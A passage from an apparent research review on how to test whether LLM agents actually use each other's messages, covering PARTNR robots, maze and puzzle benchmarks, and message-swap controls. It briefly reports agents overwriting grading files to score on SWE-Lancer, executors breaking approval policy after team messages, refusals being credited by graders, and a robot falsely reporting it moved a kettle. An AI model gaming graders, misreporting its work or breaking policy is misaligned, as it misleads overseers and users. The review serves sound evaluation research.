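Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that messages about real observations bring the agents' beliefs together, and that references to unseen things undo the gain.

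One of their examples shows how badly this can go. The pair had to carry an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot announced that it had moved the kettle. It hadn't. The humanoid reported that it couldn't find a kettle in the kitchen, but then agreed that this stage was complete. When the robot later wrote that it was still looking for the kettle, its partner corrected it and said the job was done. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and finally reported putting the kettle on a chair. The talking pair met none of the conditions, while a silent pair had met 83% of them. (The researchers add that the simulator never contained a kettle. That is hard to square with the silent pair's score, so they may mean that neither agent ever found one.)

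The humanoid had the right information from its own search but accepted its partner's false report instead. The pair failed the task because of this positive listening.

However, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call these references "hallucinated or forecasted", so the 60% to 69% is not a rate of false statements. If two agents are told to move a lamp that neither has seen yet, one can sensibly propose looking for it. Under the definition of belief convergence, this proposal would still enter the receiver's beliefs as if the sender had reported seeing a lamp, and so would a message that the lamp was nowhere to be found.

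The main count leaves out some of these cases because it includes only exact simulator names such as "toy_food_1". In a sample of 60 messages, the researchers had a language model also count ordinary phrases such as "the lamp". The share of mentioned things that neither agent had seen rose from 67% to 82%, and many of the added references were to things named in the instruction.

Some mentions may also be in the wrong category. Three steps after its message about the pineapple, the robot sent another that named the same things except the kitchen. The researchers counted two things in this second message as seen only by the sender and one as seen by neither agent. Unless the maps changed between the messages, the first count must have included the kitchen among the things neither agent had seen, although the robot had just put a toy there. The researchers used the latest copy of each map saved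 before the message, so such errors could come from an out-of-date copy or from treating rooms differently.

### Whether the agents needed to talk

Silent agents ended with an overlap of 0.92 in what they had seen. They had little left to tell each other about the house, so exploring may have replaced talking. With messages, the overlap reaches only about 0.67 + 0.19 = 0.86 even in the table's best case, which leaves out all references to unseen things.

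The conflict rate suggests how the silent agents came to know the same things. Two agents that keep choosing the same action will visit the same rooms. This wastes time, but it leaves each of them able to carry on with the chore alone. Agents that divide the house between them see different things, and then each depends on the other's reports. If those reports are wrong, the pair may be worse off than if both had searched everywhere. (Part of the gap in overlap could have a simpler cause, since pairs that stop early also explore less.)

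Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say that neither agent can solve a task alone, because the two have different abilities. But they list nothing that the robot can do and the humanoid can't. Chang and colleagues' original experiments, which gave the language models no message channel, also show that most chores didn't require a second agent. The models in the first four rows of this table are copies of Llama 3.1 70B.

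| Who did the chores | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.73 | 2,519 |
| Two agents with separate planners | 0.73 | 3,295 |
| Two agents with one shared planner | 0.74 | 2,298 |
| One shared planner that knows where everything is | 0.74 | 1,347 |
| One person | 0.93 | 3,047 |
| Two people | 0.93 | 2,370 |

The planner in the third row controls both bodies and sees everything either of them sees, so it has, in effect, perfect communication. It succeeded only one percentage point more often than two planners that couldn't communicate. Telling it the location of every object at the start didn't raise its success rate any further. Chang and colleagues attribute their models' remaining failures to mistakes such as doing steps in the wrong order or putting objects on the wrong furniture. Knowing more about the house would not prevent these mistakes.

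Messages could therefore add almost nothing to these models' success rate, though they could have saved a lot of time, since the shared planner needed 30% fewer steps than the separate ones. This makes success in PARTNR a poor test of whether agents can use messages, at least when they have plenty of time. Sonnet may differ from Llama, but its silent success rate of 0.706 was close to Llama's.

Some chores did benefit from talk. In the pineapple episode, the talking pair met all the conditions, while the silent pair met only a third. The order of steps mattered there, and the robot told its partner to wait until the first stage was complete.

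The agents' lack of need for messages explains why messaging didn't help, but not why it lowered success, since agents could ignore messages they didn't need. The kettle episode suggests that they sometimes followed bad information. Interruptions may also have done harm. Each incoming message makes the planner reconsider its next action, so a partner that writes 13 times per episode interrupts it often, whatever the content. Messaging may also have reduced conflict regardless of content, because two copies of a model that take the same actions at the same time may stop doing so once one of them spends a turn writing.

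A message swap would help separate these explanations because it would keep the interruptions but remove most of the false reports about the current chore. If success then returned to its level in the silent condition, the content of the real messages would explain the drop.

### How many episodes and how many steps

The size of the effect is less certain than the table for Sonnet suggests, because the researchers report the number of episodes inconsistently. They planned 100 episodes and dropped 20 that never reached an end in at least one condition with dialogue. Their paper gives the number behind the Sonnet results as 100 in the text and 80 in the table's caption, but neither number fits the reported success rates. With 80 episodes, for example, a success rate could be 0.700 or 0.713 but not the reported 0.706. The only number up to 100 that fits all five success rates is 51, which gives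 36 successes in silence, 27 with messages that use up a turn and 21 with messages that don't.

If there were 51 episodes, the first drop is a net loss of nine. That could mean one episode, such as the one with the pineapple, succeeded only with messages and ten succeeded only without them. If messages made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. For the same net loss, the evidence would be weaker if more episodes had succeeded only with messages. The loss of 15 with free messages would be harder to attribute to chance.

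The result for Mistral Large is much weaker. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report p < 0.01 for the drop in every model, using a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired results. But each episode either succeeds or fails, so Mistral's drop of 0.05 means a net loss of at most five episodes in 100. Even if five episodes failed only with messages and none failed only without them, an exact test would give p = 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. Unless they ran each episode several times, the Mistral result could easily be chance.

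Some of the alignment figures are also inconsistent. In the free-message condition where the prompt invited more messages, observation convergence is 0.75 and belief convergence is 0.63. The difference should be −0.12, but the table lists −0.07.

The disagreement about the step budget matters most for interpreting the results. The paper gives each episode 10,000 simulator steps, while Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's conference slides give 2,000. The pineapple episode ran for 6,869 steps, so the limit can't have been 2,000 in that run. With 10,000 steps, a silent pair has about three times as long as Llama's silent pairs needed on average, and has time to search every room twice. A limit of 2,000 would stop many silent pairs before they finished, and telling a partner where the lamp is might then decide the outcome. The researchers don't report comparing different budgets, so it remains open whether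 talking would help under a shorter limit.

### Other embodied agents that talk

All three models date from 2024, so the results say little about the best models of late 2026. Evidence from slightly newer models is more favourable to talk. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, added their own message channel to PARTNR and compared silent agents with four kinds of talking agents:

- RoCo agents discuss the task for three rounds at the start and then work in silence.
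- CoELA agents draft a message before every action and decide whether to send it.
- CommPARTNR agents can choose to write instead of acting, much like Sonnet when messages cost a turn.
- LLawCo agents can also write at any time, but have further training.

| Model | Silent | RoCo | CoELA | CommPARTNR | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
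| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Without further training, talking agents did worse than silent ones in nine of twelve comparisons. CoELA, whose developers had reported that it improved success on simpler tasks, did worse than silent agents with every model. But Qwen3, released in 2025, gained five points with RoCo and six with CommPARTNR. On a validation set of 1,000 episodes, a gain of six points is unlikely to be chance. The two Llama models, released in 2024, did worse when talking in all six of their comparisons. Newer models may write or judge messages better, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

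A tighter limit, such as 2,000 steps, might favor RoCo agents over silent ones, because with some models they took fewer steps. With Gemma, RoCo agents averaged 1,838 steps and silent agents 3,547, while the RoCo agents' success rate was only three points lower. With the larger Llama model, RoCo agents averaged 2,408 steps instead of 3,295, and their success rate was seven points lower. However, some episodes may have been shorter because the agents stopped too early, and with the smaller Llama model RoCo agents took longer than silent ones.

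LLawCo agents learn from their own attempts. A language model reads their failed episodes and writes up to five general rules, such as keeping an accurate record of where objects are. It then selects successful episodes that follow the rules and justifies each action by referring to one of the rules. The agents train on these examples, and their prompt includes the rules. They sent 0.9 to 1.9 messages per episode, far fewer than Sonnet, and beat silent agents with three of the four models.

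That comparison favours the agents that talk, because the silent ones had no further training. Chang and colleagues trained a silent Llama 3.1 8B planner on the larger model's successful episodes, and it reached 0.70 with the larger model as its partner. The untrained silent version in the table scored 0.62. The set-ups differ, but training on good examples can evidently help agents that never exchange a message. In a different household task, Zhou and colleagues changed one rule so that the agent acted immediately instead of beginning with a plan. The share of cases in which it chose to send a message fell from 92% to 19%, so the rules affect how often an agent writes. To find out how much the messages contributed to success, the researchers would have to give silent agents the same training as the talking ones.

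## Tasks that give each agent part of the information

One agent could do most of the household chores alone, so the robots' success rate was poor evidence of how well they used messages. A designer can avoid this problem by dividing the information so that neither agent has enough to succeed alone. But the designer has to check that the division works, because an agent that lacks half the information may still find a way to succeed without the other's messages.

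### A division that didn't force anyone to talk

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned a logic puzzle into a tabletop game. Two players sort objects into four bins, using clues such as that two objects belong in the same row. The researchers divided a minimal set of clues between the players. Removing any clue would leave several possible solutions, so neither player can work out the solution alone.

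They then fine-tuned small language models on example games. Some Llama agents that couldn't send messages still won more than 81% of their games. GPT-4o, which had no training on the game, won 51% when it could ask and answer freely, and 80% when a program filtered out bad moves.

Peng and colleagues attribute the silent agents' wins to guessing and memorised patterns of moves. Silent agents also made more placements that the game rejected, which suggests why guessing worked, since two players can find an object's bin by trying all four if the game rejects every wrong placement. In a study with 30 people, silent agents needed about as many steps as talking ones, but people found the silent agents more confusing.

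In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) checked how each task divided the facts between agents before adding it to their benchmark, HiddenBench. GPT-4.1 had to pick the right option at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share. Only 57 of 200 computer-generated tasks passed.

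The upper threshold shows that the task is solvable, and the lower one shows that one agent's share of the information is not enough. These thresholds are a good check for HiddenBench, because its agents only choose an option. A game that responds to each move also needs a baseline without messages, as the silent Llama agents show.

### Mazes with half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, divide maps instead of clues. Each maze is a 6 × 6 grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls. They make two copies of the map and hide a random half of the cells in one and the remaining half in the other, so that the copies together show everything. In their 4 × 4 illustration, one shortest route passes through five cells between the start and the goal. One agent sees the first, third and fifth of these cells, and the other sees the second and fourth.

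Each agent knows that its partner has a different view of the same maze. They must agree on every move, have up to 50 turns, and can describe the maze in any way they like. The game gives no signal when they walk into a wall, so they can't find the route by trial and error.

Because the agents can write "down" or use coordinates, a language model reads the transcript and extracts the moves they agreed on. A program then tries many interpretations of the coordinates, such as row first or column first, and uses the most favourable one. The main score is

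(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance that remains from the pair's last valid position. A pair that walks into a wall two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes. Each model worked alone, first with the complete map and then with both half-maps. Two copies of the model then worked together with one half-map each. Combining two maps is hard in itself, so the second condition is a useful control. About a third of the models did significantly worse with both half-maps than with the complete map. Nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. The table shows some of the paired results.

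| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Score with partial credit | Mazes solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Partial credit can be misleading here. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 0.39 is equivalent to moving about three steps closer to the goal on an eight-step route, and a pair can often do that using cells that one agent can already see.

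The rate of complete solutions still needs a baseline. Agents that couldn't communicate would score zero because they could never agree on a move, so the useful comparison is a single agent with half a map. Davidson and colleagues don't report this baseline, but we can estimate it roughly. An eight-step route has seven cells between the start and the goal, and the agent can see only about half of them. If it assumes the rest are open, and each is open 70% of the time, its route will work about 0.7³·⁵ = 29% of the time. It could do better by choosing a route through cells it can see.

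GPT-4.1's score of 23% is therefore weak evidence that its pairs exchanged anything useful, but GPT-5's 97% is far higher than guessing could achieve. Claude Sonnet 4's score is probably too low, because its agents sometimes split up to explore separately and the grader couldn't follow two routes at once.

The drop from solo to paired play has several causes, as with the no-user condition of τ²-bench. A model working alone could review its whole route before submitting it and didn't need agreement for each step.

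### The effect of who speaks first

When two different models play together, the result can depend on which one writes the first message. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 and solved 52% of the mazes when o3 started, but scored 0.62 and solved 31% when GPT-4.1 mini started. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano scored 0.65 when the stronger model started and 0.45 when the weaker one did. But o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 in either order.

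The opening messages suggest a reason. In the published example, o3 opens by listing every cell of its map with coordinates and asking for the missing ones, while GPT-4.1 mini explains what the symbols mean and asks what its partner sees near the start. When GPT-4.1 mini goes first, o3 partly copies its partner's approach and discusses the next step instead of sharing its own map.

The conference version of *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also describes an experiment in which o3 wrote only the opening message and a copy of the weaker model then replaced it. That one message substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have given them the solution. This is good evidence of positive listening, because changing a single message improved the performance of the same weak models.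 When o3 took over later in a conversation started by two weak models, it helped less the longer they had already been talking.

Across 53 pairings, those that did more to establish a common picture of the maze also scored higher (r = 0.69). The researchers gave credit for agreeing on the start and goal, sharing the maps and merging them. This correlation is less convincing than the experiment with the opening message, because other language models did the labelling and stronger models tend to be better at everything.

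### Which PARLEY puzzles need talk

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles, each of which divided information or tools between the agents in a different way. The agents had 30 turns per conversation, and on each turn an agent could make up to ten tool calls to look at the screen, act or write to its partner. They succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations.

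| Puzzle | What each agent has | Success | Median turns when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing scenes | Each sees the same scene, but with two different objects missing | 80% | 5 |
| Grid | Both see the same grid; one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 4 |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% | 19 |
| Abstract shapes | One sees a sequence of four shapes, and the other has to reproduce it | 34% | 13 |

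The grid puzzle doesn't require conversation because both agents have the same visual information, including the target pattern. One can put an X wherever the target has an X, and the other can do the same with O. A silent pair could finish in two turns, so a success rate of 73% is no evidence that the agents used each other's messages. GPT-4o's difficulty seems to have been visual, since about 97% of the visual misreadings that Hernandez and Wilson identified occurred in this puzzle. Excluding this puzzle, the average success rate is 56.3%.

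The other three puzzles do divide the information, but the game's feedback reveals some of it. In the shapes puzzle, there are 1,680 possible sequences of four different shapes chosen from eight, too many to guess blindly, but the game reports how many shapes are wrong after each submission. The agent could change one shape at a time and check whether that number falls. Each of the four positions has at most seven alternatives, so the agent would need no more than 29 submissions. It has 15 turns of ten tool calls each, and a change and a submission take two calls, so it could easily make that many submissions unless some other rule limits them.

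The map puzzle has a similar loophole, because the game signals when an obstacle blocks a move. A 5 × 5 map with four obstacles has 21 open cells. An agent that explores it systematically needs at most 64 moves: 40 to visit every open cell and backtrack, 4 failed moves into obstacles, and 20 into the edges. The agent has 150 tool calls. In the scenes puzzle, the game signals when an agent reports the wrong object, so the agent might succeed by naming one object after another.

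GPT-4o probably didn't win many games this way. In the shapes puzzle, it sometimes resubmitted a sequence that the game had already rejected, and it failed two times out of three. But Hernandez and Wilson don't report running the puzzles without messages, so we can't tell how much of the success depended on the messages.

The same uncertainty affects their attempt to improve collaboration. They added instructions to the agents' prompts, and success rose from 60.5% to 70.5% (p = 0.019). Some instructions concern the partner, such as asking a specific question when something is unclear. Others tell the agent to trust tool results, work by elimination and change only one thing at a time, which is close to the silent strategy for the shapes puzzle. The agents could have improved by using the game's feedback better, without changing how they used each other's messages.

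### Shared wording without a shared history

In repeated reference games, where players describe the same objects many times, people's descriptions get shorter. One player might start with "the figure that looks like an orange dinosaur", and soon both just say "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of agreement between two speakers on how to describe an object a conceptual pact.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people, whose games came from an existing collection. In each game, both players see a board of 20 abstract pieces, but only one sees which piece is the target. That player describes it, and the other has to pick it out. They swap roles after a correct choice. The agents identified pieces by two-letter labels that they were forbidden to mention in conversation.

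Agents succeeded in 95.03% of rounds and people in 99.79%. A guesser that ignored the description would pick the right piece 5% of the time, so the agents must have been using each other's messages.

The difference between the two success rates means less than it seems. All 45 agent sessions ended when one of the agents revealed a label, and there were also 45 failed rounds, so the failures may be the rounds in which an agent did this. Failures became more likely later in a session, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a failure to benefit from shared history. But if the failures were leaks, the agents may instead have become worse at following the rule against revealing labels as the conversation grew longer.

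People needed an average of 3.93 turns per correct guess in their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session, while agents averaged 2.03 throughout. An agent round takes at least two turns, one to describe the piece and one to announce a guess, so the agents had almost no room to improve. Their steady average therefore doesn't show that they failed to adapt.

The length of the descriptions is better evidence. Between the first and second time a piece was the target, people's descriptions shrank from 29 words to 15, while the agents' shrank from 72 to 69. Long descriptions take people effort. The agents could have shortened theirs a great deal, but nothing in the task gave them a reason to, because they lost no points for length.

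Agents did use much of the same wording as their partners. To test whether this came from their shared history, Wang and colleagues constructed pseudo-dyads, which are artificial pairs of speakers who never met:

1. They take a round from one real pair.
2. They look for a round from another pair with the same target at about the same point in the game, preferring rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
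3. They repeat this for further rounds from the same two pairs, and treat the matched rounds as one conversation.
4. They measure how often a turn contains an expression that both sides use, and compare the result with real pairs.

If the shared wording comes from the partners' history, it should mostly disappear in the pseudo-dyads. It did for people. In real pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression, and the odds were nearly seven times higher than in pseudo-dyads. For agents, the average share was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-dyads, so they shared about as much wording with agents they had never met as with their own partners.

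This control resembles a message swap, but the researchers apply it to finished conversations, so no agent receives a message from the wrong partner. It tests where the shared wording came from, not whether the guesser needed the description.

I think the comparison also exaggerates the contrast between people and agents. Two GPT-5 agents are copies of the same model, so they are likely to describe a piece more similarly than two strangers would. Agents in a pseudo-dyad also described exactly the same piece, whereas the pieces in the human rounds only had to match in outline and could differ in colour or size. A typical turn contains about 59 words or word fragments, so almost any two descriptions of the same piece will overlap somewhere. With both averages near 1, the measure could hardly have detected an effect of shared history.

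Real agent pairs did differ from pseudo-dyads on a cruder count, with about 3.4 distinct shared expressions per round compared with about 2.2. Some of that gap may arise because the real sessions were longer, which gave more opportunities for overlap, or because guessers repeat words from the description they have just read.

Even so, the game illustrates an important distinction. An agent that listens may respond only to the latest message. It adapts to its partner if its behaviour also depends on their earlier exchanges. If π(o, m, h) is its behaviour given observation o, message m and history h with this partner, adaptation means that

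π(o, m, h) ≠ π(o, m, h′)

for some other history h′. The GPT-5 agents had to listen to succeed, but they could do so while describing each piece almost as if for the first time. High success in a task with divided information is therefore compatible with very little adaptation.

Adaptation doesn't always help. In the mazes, o3 adapted to GPT-4.1 mini by copying its one-step-at-a-time planning, and the pair did worse.

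### When partners already share much of what they know

One objection to these tasks is that they are artificial. Colleagues usually know many of the same things, whereas these tasks deliberately withhold information from each agent, such as half of a map. An agent that does badly when every step requires its partner's help might do well in ordinary work, where it can often manage alone.

We can't tell from a maze score how often an agent will need its partner in practice, but having some information in common can also make communication harder. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more time discussing facts they all know than facts only one of them knows. An agent in a maze can see exactly which cells it is missing, whereas people in an ordinary meeting may not realise that a colleague knows something they don't.

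HiddenBench reproduces this problem. In one task, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know the same seven facts, which make the wrong destination look best, and each also knows one fact that the others don't. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the town across the bridge. The agents aren't told that they have different information.

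Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. According to Li and colleagues, agents could use the private facts once an agent mentioned them, but often settled on an answer before that happened.

This design also allows for partners who can do fairly well alone. If s₀ is the score before discussion, s₁ the score afterwards and s* the score with all the facts, then the share of the possible gain that discussion achieved is

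(s₁ − s₀) / (s* − s₀).

On the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to people, human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people given all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, while the model given all the facts scored 73.3%. Human groups therefore achieved 54% of the possible gain and GPT-4.1 groups achieved 31%, even though GPT-4.1 scored higher than people when given all the facts.

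In HiddenBench, the shared facts always favour a wrong answer. With three options, an agent that rejected the favoured one and guessed between the other two would be right half the time without reading a message. The agent would have to know that the tasks are built this way, but a model trained on them could learn it. Adding tasks in which the shared facts favour the right answer would remove this shortcut.

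The small size of these puzzles may be a more serious limitation than the forced asymmetry. An agent can fit its half of a 6 × 6 map into one message, so it never has to decide what its partner needs to know. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two agents with complementary clues can also share everything, although most of the models tested don't do so by default. Davidson and colleagues suggest a more realistic version, where two coding agents can each see only some of a project's files. If the files were too long to send in full, the agents would have to work out which parts their partner was missing.

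## What the cases share and how to test a new system

Two agents may be able to win without exchanging messages even when the designer divides the information between them, as in the shapes and map puzzles. Across all the cases, five explanations account for most of the success that didn't depend on messages. For each explanation, the table lists a test that detects it and a test that can miss it.

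| How agents scored without messages | Example | Test that detects it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another input held the answer | The caption in the image-guessing game | No-message baseline, trained from scratch | Retraining on one input at a time, if the network fails to learn from it |
| The grader credited inaction | Refusals in τ-bench | An agent that does nothing | Message swap |
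| Exploration replaced telling | Household robots that searched the whole house | No-message baseline with the same number of steps | Checking that neither agent starts with enough information |
| Planning or voting did the work | Cicero and multi-agent debate | A silent planner, or a vote with the same computing budget | Comparison with a single agent |
| Training gave no reason to listen | Matrix games with visible payoffs | Causal influence of communication | Measuring how informative the messages are |

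A message swap can fail to reveal that an agent is getting credit for inaction. A customer-service agent that receives another customer's request may find no matching booking and give up, which is enough to pass a refusal task. If the score stays the same after the swap, a researcher might conclude that the agent ignored the request, even though it had read it.

More than one explanation can apply to the same system. In the matrix games, agents could get most of the answer from the visible payoffs, which is also why training never rewarded them for listening. The table also leaves out agents that did worse because they listened, such as debaters who copied a wrong answer. A good evaluation must also detect this kind of failure.

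### Checking the task first

A researcher should test trivial agents first because they take little effort to build and run, and the results may make later tests unnecessary. These agents can do nothing, choose at random, list every possible answer or follow a fixed rule such as picking the largest dot. Success on a task that any of them can pass is not evidence of communication. If they all fail, the researcher has ruled out only the shortcuts she thought of. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of programming agents, without solving anything, by overwriting the files that grade its work. Testing an agent that does nothing would probably not have revealed this flaw.

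Zhu and colleagues also recommend the opposite check, which is to run a program that carries out a known solution. If this program fails, the task or the grader is broken, so a pair's failure on the task is not evidence that the pair communicates badly.

The next step is to run a no-message baseline with as many steps and as much computation and training as the talking pair gets. If the silent pair does equally well, the task doesn't require communication, though the talking pair may still use its messages. If the silent pair does much worse, the channel helped, perhaps only through the extra computation of reading and writing messages. Even then, the task may not require communication, since a better agent might solve it silently.

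Giving one agent all the information shows how hard the task would be if sharing were perfect. If the solo agent fails, a pair that fails may still have communicated well. If the solo agent succeeds where the pair fails, the difficulty comes from working together, which includes agreeing on each move as well as exchanging facts. A high solo score doesn't show that a successful pair used its messages. In simple tasks, a researcher can instead calculate the best possible answer from the combined evidence, as Chu and Shen do with Bayes' rule, so that a solo agent's mistakes don't make the task look harder than it is.

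### Changing the messages

Once the task has passed these checks, the researcher can alter the messages. If deleting them doesn't lower an agent's score, the agent may still obey its partner, as in the four rooms. If the score does drop, the messages may have supplied information, or their arrival alone may have triggered an action.

Running a message swap as well allows a researcher to separate these two effects, as Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, demonstrate. If U₀ is the average score with no message, U₁ the score with a message about another question and U₂ the score with the real message, then

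U₂ − U₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁).

U₁ − U₀ is the effect of receiving any message of this type, and U₂ − U₁ is the effect of the message being about the right question.

Zhang and Emu applied this to two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose partners sent them internal numerical states instead of text. The table shows the accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model and test | Real message instead of none (U₂ − U₀) | Another question's message instead of none (U₁ − U₀) | Real message instead of another question's (U₂ − U₁) |
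|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, school science | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| 8B, school science | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| 4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the smaller model in school mathematics, messages seem to make almost no difference overall because two effects nearly cancel. Receiving a message lowered the model's score by about six points, and the right content raised it by about five. In competition mathematics, more than half of its 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Many of these figures are imprecise because each row has only 40 to 100 questions, but the 95% intervals for both of the smaller model's school mathematics effects exclude zero.

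Zhang and Emu add a condition in which the receiver writes the message to itself, using as much computation as the partner would. In school mathematics, the smaller model did no better with its partner's message than with its own (−2.00 points, an interval that includes zero). The message's content was useful, but the model apparently didn't need a partner to supply it.

This comparison can mislead on its own. In competition mathematics, the larger model scored 10 points higher with its partner's message than with its own, and Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value. But the model also scored 10 points higher with the partner's message than with no message, so its own message had not helped. A message about a different problem raised its score by 8 points. On these estimates, most of the partner's advantage did not come from its work on the problem.

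*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) found that the mere presence of a text message can also affect an agent. (This is a different Zhu from the lead author of the benchmark checklist.) Zhu had teams of language models carry out office tasks governed by a policy, such as making a payment that needs approval. Zhu saved the team's messages and then gave the last agent, the executor, either the real message, no message or a neutral message in the same format. The executor could check the requirement before acting, act directly or do nothing.

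In teams of four, the executor broke the policy in 21.4% of risky cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with no message. About 16 points of the increase therefore came from the content of the message and about 4 from having a message at all. The real messages also helped executors complete harmless tasks, so blocking them would have made executors worse at those tasks.

Zhu built a second set of tasks in which the executor needed information from its team to complete the safe check. The real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 points compared with no message. An evaluation of a new system should include a few tasks like these, in which messages are known to be necessary. If altering the messages doesn't lower the score on these tasks, either the agent is getting the information another way or the altered messages never reached it.

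In ordinary tasks, an unchanged score after a swap shows only that the content of the messages made no difference to success on average. Gains and losses may have cancelled out, as they nearly did on the medical exam questions, so the researcher should also count how often the agent's actions changed. That count needs its own baseline, because language models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) provides two baselines, one from moving each multiple-choice option down one place and the other from giving the receiver a message about a different question.

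To find out whether an agent follows the cue or the message, the researcher should test it on episodes where the two conflict. These should include some where only the message is right and some where only the cue is right. An agent that does well in both kinds must be using something else to judge between them, such as the reasoning in the message. An agent that always follows the cue might still use messages when it has no cue.

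Removing unreliable messages can help an agent that follows wrong messages too readily, but making it listen more closely does not. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, removing such messages recovered part of the accuracy that the receivers had lost.

### New partners and the content of messages

Testing the agent with unfamiliar partners can show whether its success depends on a private code. A lower score may mean that it does, but the new partner may also know less or explain things badly, and human partners may distrust a program, as they did with Cicero. If the score stays the same, the agent may be able to interpret messages from many partners, or it may ignore them all. The image-guessing questioners did about equally well with either answerer because they barely used the answers. It is better to run the message swap first because it can show whether the agent uses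 its partner's messages.

Measures of message content come last, because a message can be informative without being used. They are most useful for locating a failure that the other tests have already found. Chu and Shen separate three requirements for successful communication: the message format has to preserve the necessary information, the sender has to pick out the relevant facts, and the receiver has to use them correctly. If the crucial fact is in the message and the receiver still gets the answer wrong, the failure is in the receiver. If the fact is missing, the receiver had nothing to use, so an unchanged score after a swap doesn't show that it ignores messages.

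*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) argues that evaluations should also measure how agents reach a shared understanding and repair mistakes. In its example, one agent asks another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM, and the other confirms. The exchange looks successful, but the agents have wrongly assumed they are in the same time zone.

An evaluator could check whether the agent asked about the time zone before booking, but should count the question only if a different answer would have changed what the agent did. The evaluator can test this by changing the answer. Counting every question would create a new shortcut, because an agent could earn credit by asking questions and ignoring the answers.

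### Whether altered messages are a fair test

Altered messages may also lower a score simply because they are unusual. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing part of a model's computation can lower its performance. The replacement can remove information the model was using (deletion), or insert information that misleads the model or contradicts the rest of its input (spoofing).

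Li and Janson minimise spoofing by searching for the one fixed replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, in a sentence-completion task. For the median component, the best fixed replacement did only 17.7% as much harm as a value borrowed from another input, which is also what a message swap uses. These experiments replaced components inside a network, not messages between agents, but they suggest that spoofing could cause much of the drop after a swap.

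A fluent paraphrase of the real message is a useful control because it changes the wording but keeps the content. If paraphrases leave the score unchanged and swaps lower it, unfamiliar wording did not cause the drop. If both lower the score equally, the drop is not evidence that the agent uses the content.

A message may also not fit the episode, like the one about the red sofa, and a paraphrase doesn't control for that. To control for it, the researcher can change one fact in the real message to another that is possible in that episode, such as replacing "kitchen" with "study". She can also match swapped messages more closely to the originals. *LatBridge* (2026), another study of agents that exchange internal states, takes its replacements from the same type of task and matches them by length. It also varies how much of the message it replaces, from none to all, to see how quickly accuracy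 falls.

Li and Janson's method suggests trying several neutral messages as a further control, such as "I have nothing to report", and using the one that lowers the score least. None of these messages contains the missing information, so if the others lower the score more, the extra drop must come from their wording. The researcher should choose the message using separate episodes, so that she doesn't pick one that did well by chance.

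Developers who train their own agents can blank some of the messages during training so that missing messages become familiar to the agent. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, added training examples with most of the words removed when training text classifiers. The classifiers became much more robust to missing words, and their ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average. But a dialogue agent trained this way might learn to manage without its partner, and the test results would then no longer apply to an agent trained in the usual way.

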